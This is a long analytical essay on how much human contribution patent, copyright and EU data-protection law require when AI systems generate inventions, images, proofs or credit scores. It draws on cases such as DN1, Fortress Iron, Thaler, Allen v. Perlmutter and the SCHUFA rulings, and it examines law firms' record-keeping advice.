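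For the antibiotic DN1, the researchers specified much less in advance. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) sought compounds against *Staphylococcus aureus*, including drug-resistant strains. They let two generative programs build molecules without a required chemical fragment. *Generative AI comes up with novel antibiotic structures* (Breindl, 2025) reports that the programs started from ammonia, methane, water or nothing at all. According to MIT News' *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria*, the only constraints were the general rules of how atoms join.

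The programs generated more than 29 million compounds. The researchers screened these by computer, keeping those that a model predicted would kill the bacterium and removing any that were likely to poison human cells, had other chemical drawbacks or resembled known antibiotics. About 90 were left, and the researchers managed to make and test 22. Six worked well in a dish, and the best, DN1, cleared a skin infection in mice.

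Nobody at MIT knew the structure of DN1 before a program generated it. The researchers had a goal and a very good search method, but under the AZT decision a research plan is not conception. They could still argue that they became inventors later, in the laboratory. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), the patent office's board held that a researcher who identified the active structure among several was its inventor, because nobody had conceived it earlier. If a program cannot legally conceive anything, nobody had conceived DN1 before the team picked it out of the 22. But in *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), the person who screened compounds and first confirmed that one was active lost to the person who had already thought of its structure. DN1's case differs only in that software, rather than a person, generated the structure first.

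The chemists would also have an argument if they had to devise a special way of making DN1. In *Falana v. Kent State University* (2012), the Federal Circuit treated the inventor of a specific synthesis method as a co-inventor of the compounds made with it. Training the AI models is a weaker basis for claiming inventorship. The laboratory had built its own models to predict which compounds kill bacteria, and Fierce Biotech's *Generative AI models build new antibiotics starting from a single atom* mentions a training library of about 40,000 chemicals. Under the 2024 guidance, training a system for a specific problem might count. But a model that predicts activity helps scientists choose among structures without giving them the idea for any particular one.

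For gonorrhoea, the team in the same study first searched a library of chemical fragments and, after several rounds of experiments and calculations, chose one, which they called F1. The programs then built about 7 million molecules around F1, and one of these, NG1, killed the bacterium in mice. The researchers already had part of NG1, and evidence that this part mattered, before a program completed the molecule. The same researchers may therefore have inventorship claims of quite different strength for two compounds in the same paper.

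In the other two examples, software found a new use for an old drug and improved an enzyme. Mumau and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025 that researchers had identified TNF, a molecule involved in inflammation, as a promising target in idiopathic multicentric Castleman's disease, a rare disorder of the lymph nodes. Separately, an AI system scored approved drugs against diseases and ranked adalimumab highest for this one. A patient who had not responded to other treatments then went into long remission on it. Adalimumab is a well-known TNF blocker, so a specialist who had settled on TNF might have chosen it using ordinary skill. In that case, the humans' idea was nearly complete without the ranking, but it might also be too obvious to patent.

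Bing He and colleagues described in *Nature Communications* in 2026 how Tencent's system ORI proposed sequences for chitinase, an enzyme that breaks down chitin, and used test results to propose better ones. The final enzyme still worked at about 85°C, far above what natural versions tolerate. A human who asked for a heat-resistant chitinase would have set a goal, but the sequence that met it came from repeated proposals and tests.

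None of this establishes who the lawful inventors are. A court would need the claims, the full facts and the scientists' testimony, and published papers provide at most a small part of that. Scientists write papers to report what they found, and an editor has no reason to ask which scientist first thought of a particular group of atoms.

### A contributor nobody can add

The Federal Circuit decided *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* on 2 April 2026. The case was about railings and did not involve AI. The law firm Schwabe summarizes the facts in *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc* (2026). In 2013 the owner of Fortress had an idea for a railing and developed it with an employee and a Chinese supplier. Two people at the supplier, Lin and Huang, suggested changes that went into the final design, but Fortress named only its owner and its employee on the patent applications. When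 Fortress sued a competitor, Digger, in 2021, Digger learned of Lin and Huang, and Fortress agreed that both were co-inventors. Fortress found Lin and added him to the patents, but it could not find Huang, who had left his job in 2016 without a forwarding address.

Under US law, a mistake about inventors does not invalidate a patent if the owner can correct it. But a court can order a correction only after all "parties concerned" have had notice and a chance to be heard. The judges held that Huang was a concerned party, whether or not he had any money at stake. IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court's View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026) reports that they drew the "necessary and opposite implication" from the statute, that a patent is invalid if the owner cannot correct the mistake. They also rejected Fortress's argument that naming one true inventor should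 be enough, so Fortress had no valid patent to enforce against Digger.

A month later, Fortress Iron's *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026) said that its lawyers had since found Huang and asked the patent office to add him, which the office had not yet done. The petition also complained that the ruling gives a "kill switch" to every co-inventor, including former employees who signed away their rights long ago and may now work for a competitor.

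Fortress could keep looking for Huang, but a patent owner whose missing contributor is an AI has nobody to add. *Who Invented That?* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concluded within two weeks of the ruling that if a lawsuit shows an AI conceived the whole invention, there would seem to be no lawful inventor to substitute and no way to save the patent. An anonymous commenter on IPWatchdog's report had gone further on the day of the decision, predicting that no patent could be corrected if its claims were not entirely traceable to humans.

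That wider version is the greater risk, because few inventions come from an AI alone. Suppose a chemist sets the target and the binding site, and a program supplies the structure. If the program's contribution was significant, the chemist's conception may have been incomplete. In that case, the patent named the wrong inventor from the start and could be corrected only by adding the program, which the law forbids. One proposed solution is to let owners file without naming any inventor.

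The ruling does not fully support that argument. The statute defines an inventor as an individual, and the Federal Circuit has held that this means a human being, so an AI that helped is not an omitted inventor. The USPTO said in 2024 that an invention can still be patentable even though the applicant cannot name an AI as an inventor. The problem arises only if the human's own idea was incomplete, and the USPTO has an answer to that too. In its 2025 guidance, it cites an old rule that inventors may "use the services, ideas, and aid of others" and still be inventors. It also cites the Supreme Court's 1853 decision on Samuel Morse, who had asked the best scientists he could find for advice about the telegraph. The Court said it made no difference whether an inventor learned something from books or from conversation.

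This reply works well for rentosertib, where chemists with a detailed design in mind took suggestions from a program. It is less convincing for DN1. The rule protects a person who used others' ideas to arrive at an invention, and it assumes that the person did arrive at one. The rule also has a limit, since human helpers can become co-inventors. Everyone agreed that Lin and Huang were co-inventors, although they only suggested changes to someone else's railing. If a program had made the same suggestions, the USPTO would call it a tool. A court would still have to decide whether the owner's idea was complete without those suggestions, and the USPTO's guidance does not bind courts. In *Thaler v. Vidal* the Federal Circuit expressly left aside inventions that people make with AI assistance.

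The trap matters mainly in lawsuits, where someone has a reason to check who conceived the invention. An American company accused of infringing a patent has a strong reason to object if a person was named for a machine's work, because it escapes liability if the patent is invalidated. In Europe, hardly anyone has a reason to object. Crowell & Moring advises such defendants to seek evidence of how the inventors used AI. But they must prove the patent invalid by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, and the patent owner holds most of that evidence. If a patent is never litigated, the question may never come up, though a careful buyer might raise it. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that investors should price uncertainty about who invented something as a separate risk.

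Not all patent lawyers are alarmed. In *AI Does Not Destroy Patent Rights*, Akopyan (2026) accepts some of the warnings but thinks most misidentify what went wrong, and blames "bad channels and bad judgment".

### What lawyers tell companies to write down

In June 2026, the law firm Sterne Kessler published a detailed procedure in the magazine *Corporate Counsel* for organising research so that human conception is real and the company can prove it. It begins with an imaginary laboratory where a generative model and robots look for a better enzyme. The platform designs the experiments, runs them, learns from the results and finds a mutation that makes the enzyme twenty times more active. A human only presses "start" and reads the answer. The firm says that the invention may have no inventor, and that naming someone anyway would add a second defect, since a patent may become unenforceable if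 its owner knowingly misstated who invented it.

Under this procedure, scientists write a *conception report* before they use any AI. They describe the product they want, the closest existing product, and how theirs should perform in comparison. They state the specific problem they want the AI to help with, then list the limits and design criteria they have set for it and explain why these should help.

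During the project they keep a *work report* on the prompts, the responses, the rounds of revision and their own judgements. The firm is unsure how much to keep. A complete log can support the scientist's account, but a challenger already has a heavy burden of proof, and a detailed log of prompts "can potentially be recast against the inventor". A plan with no prompts attached might also look bad. The firm therefore suggests a blanket policy of keeping some data, such as the number of results or rounds and the reasons for the final choice, but perhaps not all of it.

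It also suggests setting a minimum of five, ten or more iterations with the AI before scientists can ask for a patent filing. This would show that they refined and evaluated results and did not just accept an answer.

When they do want a patent, they fill in an *invention disclosure form*, attach both reports, and explain how many iterations they did and why. They state which AI result they want to protect, which ones they decided not to pursue, and their reasons. They also describe the tests they ran and why they chose them, along with the further experiments they plan for the next 12 months and what they expect these to add. The company regularly trains its scientists in all this and updates the training as the technology changes.

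This advice from one firm is good evidence of how patent lawyers are responding to the rules, but it doesn't show how many companies follow it or whether a court would accept the resulting file.

Some of these steps could change who invents. A scientist who has to explain her design criteria in advance may think harder about them, and if she decides that the molecule must bond with Cys108, she has contributed a feature that may end up in the claim. A scientist who rejects the program's top-ranked candidate for a reason the program could not take into account, and alters the second-ranked one, has also added something. Records matter even when the conception is beyond doubt, because an inventor who cannot describe the idea has trouble proving later that she had it.

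The name "conception report" is misleading, though. The firm says that defining the problem, the constraints and the approach establishes "a baseline of conception". But under the AZT decision, a problem and an approach are a research plan rather than a conception. In the firm's example, a scientist could have completed the whole report on the morning of the experiment without including the mutation. The report proves only that a human had a purpose, which nobody was likely to dispute.

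The minimum number of iterations is even weaker. If the program gives the winning structure at the first attempt, the scientist must go through four more rounds before filing, and the file will describe a collaboration that contributed nothing. A scientist can also type "try again" ten times. The number of rounds doesn't show whether the human's replies changed the molecule, which is what Chiodo and colleagues' distinction between real and trivial questions was meant to capture. The firm says it wants engagement and not arbitrary hurdles, but a company can count rounds far more easily than it can check engagement.

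Testing is sometimes part of conception. Confirming that a finished idea works is not enough, as the court held of the government scientists in the AZT case. In unpredictable fields such as chemistry, however, courts sometimes accept that an inventor completes the idea only when an experiment succeeds. Asking why the scientist chose one test over another might therefore reveal a real contribution or only a routine laboratory protocol.

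Manatt's *Patent Office Scraps Prior AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance with New Guidance*, a note by another law firm, is more openly about presentation. It tells patent drafters not to describe AI as the "decision-maker" and to build a strong "conception narrative" of how human insight guided the work. It recommends teaching inventors to regard AI as a tool that does not affect inventorship. It advises litigators to expect demands for AI logs and to find out early which logs exist. A company with a genuine inventor can follow this advice honestly, and so can one whose scientists sincerely believe that reading the AI's output was enough to make them inventors. But if inventors have been taught that AI never affects inventorship, their testimony about whether it did is less reliable.

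Selective record-keeping goes further, because it affects what anyone can find out afterwards. The prompts and responses are often the best evidence of whether the scientist or the program supplied the decisive feature. In 2024 the USPTO pointed out that applicants may have to disclose evidence that a named inventor's supposed contribution came from an AI. The office has withdrawn that guidance, but the duty of candour behind it comes from older regulations. A company that keeps a complete log may therefore have to disclose it, while a company that keeps only the number of rounds and a paragraph on the final choice has no such log to disclose. The firm's policy would preserve records that show a human at work more reliably than records that might show otherwise, although the firm's reasons are ordinary legal caution and no laboratory keeps everything.

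Nobody has measured how many US patents list inventors who conceived nothing. The patent office does not collect the records needed to count them, and companies that follow this advice will have only some of those records.

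## Copyright: how much human work makes an author

The US Copyright Office, unlike the patent office, asks applicants which parts of a work a human made, and it can limit the registration to those parts. Copyright protects expression, such as the words of a novel, but not the ideas behind it. Copyright begins when someone creates the work, even if no one registers it. But a registration certificate lets a court presume the copyright is valid, and the owner of an American work generally has to register it before suing.

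The Supreme Court has defined an author as the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression. Someone who supplies only the idea is therefore not an author under copyright law, although in patent law a person who has the complete idea can be the inventor even if others build the invention. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do, and a home builder who sketched a floor plan and approved the finished drawings. Courts held that neither was an author. But a man who gave a printing firm detailed directions for a composite map could be one, because he determined the expression and the printer only had to carry out his directions.

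### A picture with no human author

Stephen Thaler, who had named DABUS as an inventor, also tried to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". Another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, produced it on its own, according to *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026). Thaler listed the machine as the author, and the Copyright Office refused to register the picture.

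In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the refusal, holding that a protected work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". The judges pointed to parts of the Copyright Act that make sense only for people. For example, a copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and an author's widow, widower or children inherit some of the rights. Other courts had rejected claims involving a wildflower garden and a monkey. In a case about a book ascribed to divine beings, a court required some human creativity and found it in the way people had selected and arranged the material.

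The ruling leaves open how much a human must do. According to Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Thaler had waived the argument that he was the author by expressly naming the machine as author. He then asked the Supreme Court whether a work could be copyrighted "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". On 2 March 2026 the Court declined to hear the case, without comment. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so Knobbe Martens goes too far in thinking that this essentially extends the rule to the whole country. As Morgan Lewis points out in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026), the Court can still take up the human authorship requirement in another case.

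### Prompts, selection and editing

The Copyright Office gave its own view of how much human work is enough in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), published that January after the Office had received more than 10,000 public comments. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the central finding, that with current technology "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make the user an author. The Office tested this with a prompt for a picture of a cat. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* reports that the picture contained what the prompt asked for, but that the program also determined the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, and added a human hand that nobody requested. The Office also rejected the argument that repeating and revising prompts makes a difference.

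The New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* lists several ways people can still get copyright protection for AI-assisted work. If they put their own drawing or text into the system and it remains perceptible in the output, they keep the copyright in that drawing or text. They can also protect their creative selection or arrangement of machine-made material, or their creative changes to it.

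Some programs let a user regenerate only a marked region of an image, a technique called inpainting. The Office accepts that this can give the user control over where individual elements go, and decides case by case whether the changes are creative enough. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, in *AI-generated image received copyright registration* (2025), calls the distinction between prompts and inpainting false, because the user also writes a prompt to fill each region. The Office has a partial answer, since someone who regenerates one corner leaves everything else in place, so the layout reflects that person's decisions even if the contents of the corner don't. But a prompt can also specify a layout, and the distinction weakens as models follow such prompts more closely.

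### "A Single Piece of American Cheese"

Kent Keirsey, chief executive of the image software company Invoke, started with an AI-generated picture and used inpainting to add or replace about 35 elements, including a half-melted slice of cheese on top of a head. For each element, he chose the region, had the software generate several versions, and picked one. Invoke (2025) says in its press release that he made the piece to demonstrate that such work could qualify for copyright.

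Invoke applied to register the picture in August 2024, and the Office refused because it saw no human authorship. The company then sent an explanation and a time-lapse video of Keirsey at work. On 30 January 2025, the day after the report came out, the Office registered the picture. It found "a sufficient amount of human original authorship" in how Keirsey had chosen and placed the pieces the software generated, according to a letter quoted in Mondaq's *A Landmark Ruling*.

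Invoke claimed only the selection, coordination and arrangement of these pieces, so the registration does not cover the pieces themselves. Another artist could probably copy the slice of cheese by itself, but not the whole composition. The certificate names Invoke as the author, not Keirsey, because US law treats an employer as the author of what its employees make for it, but a human still had to do the creative work.

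### "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial"

Jason Allen made this picture in 2022 with the image generator Midjourney, and it won a state art competition. He says he entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four candidates each time, and he could ask for variations on one he liked. Once he found an image acceptable, he corrected details in Photoshop and increased the resolution with other software. In September 2022 he applied to register the whole picture, naming himself as the sole author.

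The Office refused to register Allen's image, and upheld its refusal twice when he asked it to reconsider. It compares him to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and looks at several attempts before accepting one. It does not count his effort, because the Supreme Court held in 1991 that labour alone does not earn a copyright. The Office thinks the 624 attempts mostly show how little control he had, since each time he "could only accept the entire image" or try again. That is a little unfair, given the variations, but the process it describes is still closer to approving an image than to creating one.

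The Office also relied on examples of how Midjourney worked at the time. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. Midjourney warned in its instructions that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

Allen compares Midjourney to a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. In 1884 the Supreme Court accepted that a photographer could be an author, but the photographer in that case had posed the sitter and arranged the costume and light. Allen also argues that artists may adopt accidents as their own. A 1951 decision suggested that an engraver whose hand slips at a clap of thunder can claim the resulting line. The Copyright Office replies that the line is the engraver's own expression, whereas Midjourney generated all of Allen's image from random noise and a trained model.

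Allen's argument is hard to test because he never gave the Office his prompts. He said revealing them could be like explaining a magic trick. If the prompts had specified the number of figures, the colours of the dresses and the position of each light, he would have had a better case than someone who typed a theme and a style. The Office says he never claimed to have specified such details.

Allen sued in Colorado. He asked for judgment without a trial in August 2025, and the Office did the same in January 2026. At the end of August 2026, the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* page still listed no ruling. Even if Allen wins, he may not get his certificate, because the Office argues that the court can only send the application back for it to reconsider. The decision may also have little bearing on newer software, because the Office said that the case does not concern models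 released since early 2025, which let users revise an image step by step in plain English.

### Edits made in order to qualify

Invoke succeeded where Allen failed because it claimed much less, not because of the amount of human work involved. The Office's examiner had told Allen that his Photoshop changes added "new creative authorship", and offered to consider registering them if he excluded the image that Midjourney had generated. He refused because he wanted to register the whole picture.

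*Cheese and AI* (Patry Copyright Blog, 2025) prints Keirsey's starting image beside the registered one and remarks, "Not much difference, one might say." Keirsey made the changes in ten minutes. *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025), on a Harvard law journal's site, calls the registration as much an advertisement as a legal development. Invoke also used the occasion to introduce a tool that records how a picture was made, to help customers register their own.

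Keirsey's edits were more than nominal as decisions, because he could see what he was changing, he had several outcomes to choose from, and the picture would have been different without him. His motive and the ten minutes make no legal difference, since a photographer can compose a protected picture in a second. But someone who wanted the picture for a wall or a book cover might have been just as happy with the first version, in which case the edits would have added little for that buyer beyond a legal right. That is hard to judge here, because most of the picture's value probably comes from its being the first of its kind to be registered.

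Copyright law partly solves this problem, because trivial edits should receive only trivial protection. A patent covers the whole claimed invention, whatever the named person contributed, while a copyright registration like Invoke's covers only the human's part. In practice, the registration can protect more than it should, because anyone who copies the final picture also copies the human's arrangement. A company that keeps the machine's original version private can therefore use a few human choices to control copying of the entire image. That works less well for "American Cheese", since the first version is now public and anyone can probably use it.

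### Disclosure, checks and false statements

An applicant must tell the U.S. Copyright Office if a work contains more than a minimal amount of AI-generated material, and must exclude that material from the claim. A brief statement is enough, and the applicant doesn't have to list tools or percentages. By January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material, and a year later it said the number was in the thousands.

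These applicants either disclosed their use of AI or were caught by the Office. The Office examines about half a million applications a year and relies on what applicants submit and on its correspondence with them. It can ask questions, as it did with Allen and Invoke, but it needs a reason to ask. Allen's application did not mention AI, and the Office found out because his prize had made the national news. With a less famous picture, he might well have received a certificate for the whole image. The Office's 2023 guidance, which Terms.Law's *AI Works Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) reprints, mentions applicants who did not disclose AI material but gave it away by naming the AI in the title or the acknowledgments, which careful applicants would not do.

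After the Copyright Office learned that Kristina Kashtanova had used Midjourney for the pictures in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, it cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one. The new registration covers the text and the arrangement of text and pictures, but not the pictures. A court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information that would have led the Office to refuse it. In 2023 a court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude someone else's material. Knowingly making a false statement about an important fact is also an offence, with a fine of up to $2,500.

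All of these penalties except cancellation depend on what the applicant knew. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a mistake about the law can excuse an inaccurate application, just as a mistake about the facts can. Someone who believes that writing prompts makes them the author may therefore keep a registration that the Office would have refused, at least until somebody challenges the copyright itself. As with patents, the most likely challenger is a defendant in an infringement suit.

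### Proof of creative effort in China

Chinese courts have been more willing to accept prompting as authorship, but they want evidence of the person's creative choices. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), Li had made a picture of a young woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Liu, a blogger, had used the picture to illustrate a poem. Li showed the Beijing Internet Court how he had chosen the prompts and settings and adjusted them after seeing the first results. The court held that these choices reflected his own aesthetic judgement, recognised him as the author, and awarded him 500 yuan.

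In a case the same court publicised in 2025, a man named Zhou claimed copyright in an AI-generated picture of a cat-themed crystal pendant. He had no original records of how he made it, only a reconstruction produced afterwards. The court rejected his claim because a person who relies on AI has to prove the creative effort that went into the particular image.

Allen's 624 prompts might have made him an author in Beijing, where the court counts choices that the US Copyright Office treats as mere ideas. He would have needed original records of those choices, though. This requirement makes it harder to invent a creative process after a dispute begins, but it also penalises people who did the work and kept no records.

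### A proof signed by a machine

Mathematics has no equivalent problem, because nobody can own a theorem and no law specifies who must prove it. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that on 2 December the AI company Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by its model Claude. The paper settles the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (roughly, a well-behaved transformation of a space with infinitely many dimensions) maps some closed subspace other than the zero subspace and the whole space into itself. It proves that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. The article also reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer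 proof checkers.

The researchers could describe their part as checking because nothing depended on calling them the authors. The US Copyright Office would have refused an application to register the paper's text with Claude as the sole author, as it refused Thaler's application for his picture. The proof is valid whoever signs it, and other mathematicians can use it without asking anyone's permission.

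## Credit decisions: the bank employee who follows the score

The law requires human involvement in credit decisions to protect the person affected, whereas patent and copyright law require it mainly so that a right has an owner. Unlike a mathematician, who can check a proof without knowing who wrote it, someone refused a loan usually can't check the decision, because the bank holds the file and another company may hold the formula.

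### What the word "solely" does

Article 22(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats the article as a prohibition, so companies must obey it even if nobody complains.

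There are three exceptions. A company may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must at least be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

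All these duties depend on the word "solely". Suppose two lenders use the same software and refuse the same applicants. The first lets the software send the refusals, so it needs an exception and has to explain the logic to anyone who asks. The second pays an employee to click "refuse" whenever the software recommends it, and argues that its decisions are not solely automated. If that argument works, the second lender doesn't have to explain a formula that it may not want to reveal or may not have.

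European regulators rejected this argument in their 2018 guidelines against "fabricating human involvement". They gave the example of someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. They also expect a reviewer to consider all the relevant data, which in a loan application means more than the score. Britain has since put a test of meaningful human involvement into law.

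The guidelines don't bind courts. In its first ruling on Article 22, the CJEU avoided asking what the employee actually does.

### A loan of 5,000 euros

In July 2018 a woman called OQ in court papers applied for a 5,000-euro loan from EasyCredit, a lending service of the German bank TeamBank. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that TeamBank requested her score from SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, which holds records on 67.9 million people and answers about 320,000 inquiries a day. TeamBank classed her score of 85.96 percent as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of her ever missing a payment.

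SCHUFA scores people by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as the group has. A score of 85.96 percent therefore means roughly that one in seven people like OQ would fail to pay. That figure may be accurate for the group and still be a poor guide to how a member who has repaid everything she ever borrowed will behave.

OQ asked SCHUFA how it had reached the figure. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The regional data protection authority accepted this in June 2020. OQ appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

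According to JD Supra's *German court asks CJEU to clarify*, the Wiesbaden judges accepted that a bank is free to depart from the score and that some people with good scores still don't get loans. But they found that a poor score leads the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

### How the score became the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), the CJEU divided Article 22(1) into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

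The regulation does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. It found the second condition met because SCHUFA's computers produced the score automatically. For the third, it relied on the finding from Wiesbaden. If the bank "draws strongly" on the score, so that a poor one nearly always leads to refusal, the score itself significantly affects the applicant. The Court concluded that SCHUFA was taking an automated decision when it calculated the score, even though it was the bank that refused the loan.

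The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. The bank might have a duty to explain, but a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The Court saw a risk that companies could get around Article 22 by dividing the work this way.

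This reasoning makes the bank employee largely irrelevant to SCHUFA's position. The Court did not ask whether anyone at TeamBank had read OQ's application, how long they took, or whether they could have approved it. A score does not become merely advisory because an employee always follows it. The same lack of information also limits a conscientious employee, who may see a score of 85.96 percent and a clean payment history and suspect a mistake, but cannot find it without knowing what went into the score.

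The test is still rough, because refusals "in almost all cases" may have another cause. People with very poor scores often have unpaid debts or unstable incomes, and a loan officer who never saw a score might refuse most of them too. A more informative test would look at applicants like OQ, whose score is poor but whose file is otherwise good. If the bank refuses nearly all of them as well, its employees are following the score.

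Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) welcomes the ruling but raises a practical objection. The same score can be a decision when one lender relies on it alone and not when another treats it as one element among several. The agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how a lender will use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision. But agencies have contracts with lenders and can ask them how they will use the scores. In OQ's case, SCHUFA had even built a special scoring model for the lender.

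### What must an applicant prove?

The CJEU left it to national courts to establish whether a score was decisive in a given case, and German courts then disagreed for almost three years about the evidence they needed. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a lawyers' review of the first two years, shows the lower courts mostly siding with consumers:

- In May 2024 the Leipzig Regional Court held that an abstract risk of decisive influence was enough.
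- In March 2025 the Bamberg Regional Court inferred decisive influence from letters that banks had written and from the fact that companies pay for the score. It said the score need not be the only reason for a refusal, and awarded the claimant 1,000 euros.
- In April 2025 the Bayreuth Regional Court presumed that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA could show otherwise. The judges thought it highly unusual, in automated mass lending, for a negative SCHUFA result not to end in refusal, though they allowed that large loans might be different. They awarded 3,000 euros for several violations.

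SCHUFA announced appeals against all three judgments. The Bremen Regional Court also awarded 1,000 euros to a man who had been unable to rent a home or get insurance, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*.

The higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich were stricter, and wanted specific evidence that the score had determined the refusal in question. They would not presume this, because German law requires lenders to consider other things, such as income and assets. In a further ruling, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), OLG München rejected a claim because the claimant had not identified a decision that rested mainly on the score.

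In January 2026 the higher regional court in Bamberg took the same side in an appeal from a Würzburg judgment. In a preliminary order, OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), the judges announced that they meant to dismiss the case. The claimant had only a vague suspicion about why they had been refused a flat. The judges noted that a landlord may have many reasons, including a higher offer from someone else. They refused to make SCHUFA prove anything, because SCHUFA neither knew the landlord's reasons nor was responsible for them.

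The Bamberg judges also wrote that Article 22 applies only if the score takes effect directly, without a third party intervening on their own responsibility. Taken literally, this would let almost any employee's involvement shield the agency from Article 22. That is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's ruling, which concerned a case where a bank stood between the score and the refusal. However, the judges accepted the CJEU's test of decisive influence, and private landlords' decisions are a weaker example of score-driven decisions than those of consumer lenders.

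Germany's Federal Court of Justice settled part of the dispute on 21 October 2026, in four cases where consumers wanted SCHUFA to explain their scores. Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, reports that claimants now need to show only that a company received their score and made an adverse decision close in time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls this the "lightning and thunder" rule, because anyone who sees lightning and then hears thunder may assume that one caused the other.

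The presumption helps applicants because they cannot see how the bank made its decision. SCHUFA can't either, but it has a contract with the bank and can ask for records. It could probably rebut the presumption with a file showing that an employee refused the loan because of the applicant's income. Such files therefore become valuable, as records of human conception have in American patent disputes, and they raise the same problem, since an employee can write "income and score considered" on every refusal without considering either.

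SCHUFA still presented the ruling as a victory. The appeal court in Dresden had ordered it, almost regardless of circumstances, to disclose how it weights its criteria, but the Federal Court of Justice set those judgments aside. People can demand a deeper explanation only if a score has put them at a disadvantage. Hubrig objects that this turns a right to information into a tool for limiting damage afterwards, because nobody can inspect the calculation before it excludes them. The Federal Court followed the structure of the GDPR, which ties the duty to explain to an automated decision. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), likewise asks whether the score decisively guided what the third party did.

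ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the four cases went back to Dresden. The judges there must first decide whether the claimants were subject to such a decision, and then how much SCHUFA has to tell them. If they were, the information SCHUFA gave them in 2023 will not be enough. It consisted of tables of scores, ratings, payment probabilities and the types of data used, but did not explain the method, according to Schebitz's *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (2026).

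### "One factor among many"

Lenders and agencies reply that a score is only one of several inputs. In OQ's case, TeamBank confirmed that it requests SCHUFA's special score for every application and that the score influences several stages of the process. But it said it also considers things like verified income and existing debts.

That may be true without answering the objection. Suppose a lender requires every applicant to pass three tests, on income, debts and score. Someone with a good income and no debts who fails the score test doesn't get the loan. The lender considered three factors, but the score alone made the difference for this applicant. Lawyers call such a test a knock-out criterion. The reply is much stronger for a lender that weighs the factors against each other, so that a high income can make up for a poor score.

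The Wiesbaden court rejected TeamBank's argument in its final judgment of 19 November 2025. EasyCredit attracts riskier borrowers than ordinary banking, so the special model used TeamBank's own experience of defaults to produce harsher predictions than SCHUFA's standard score. The judges inferred the score's importance partly from this, because they thought a lender would not commission such a model unless it gave the score substantial weight. This is a sensible inference about the score's general weight, but it doesn't prove that OQ was refused a loan because of her score. A sample of files showing how often employees lent to people with poor scores would have been better evidence.

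The judges also decided what SCHUFA has to explain, relying on the CJEU's February 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). That case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month. The CJEU held that people are entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, because few people could understand it. Trade secrets don't automatically override this right, because a court or authority can examine them and balance the interests.

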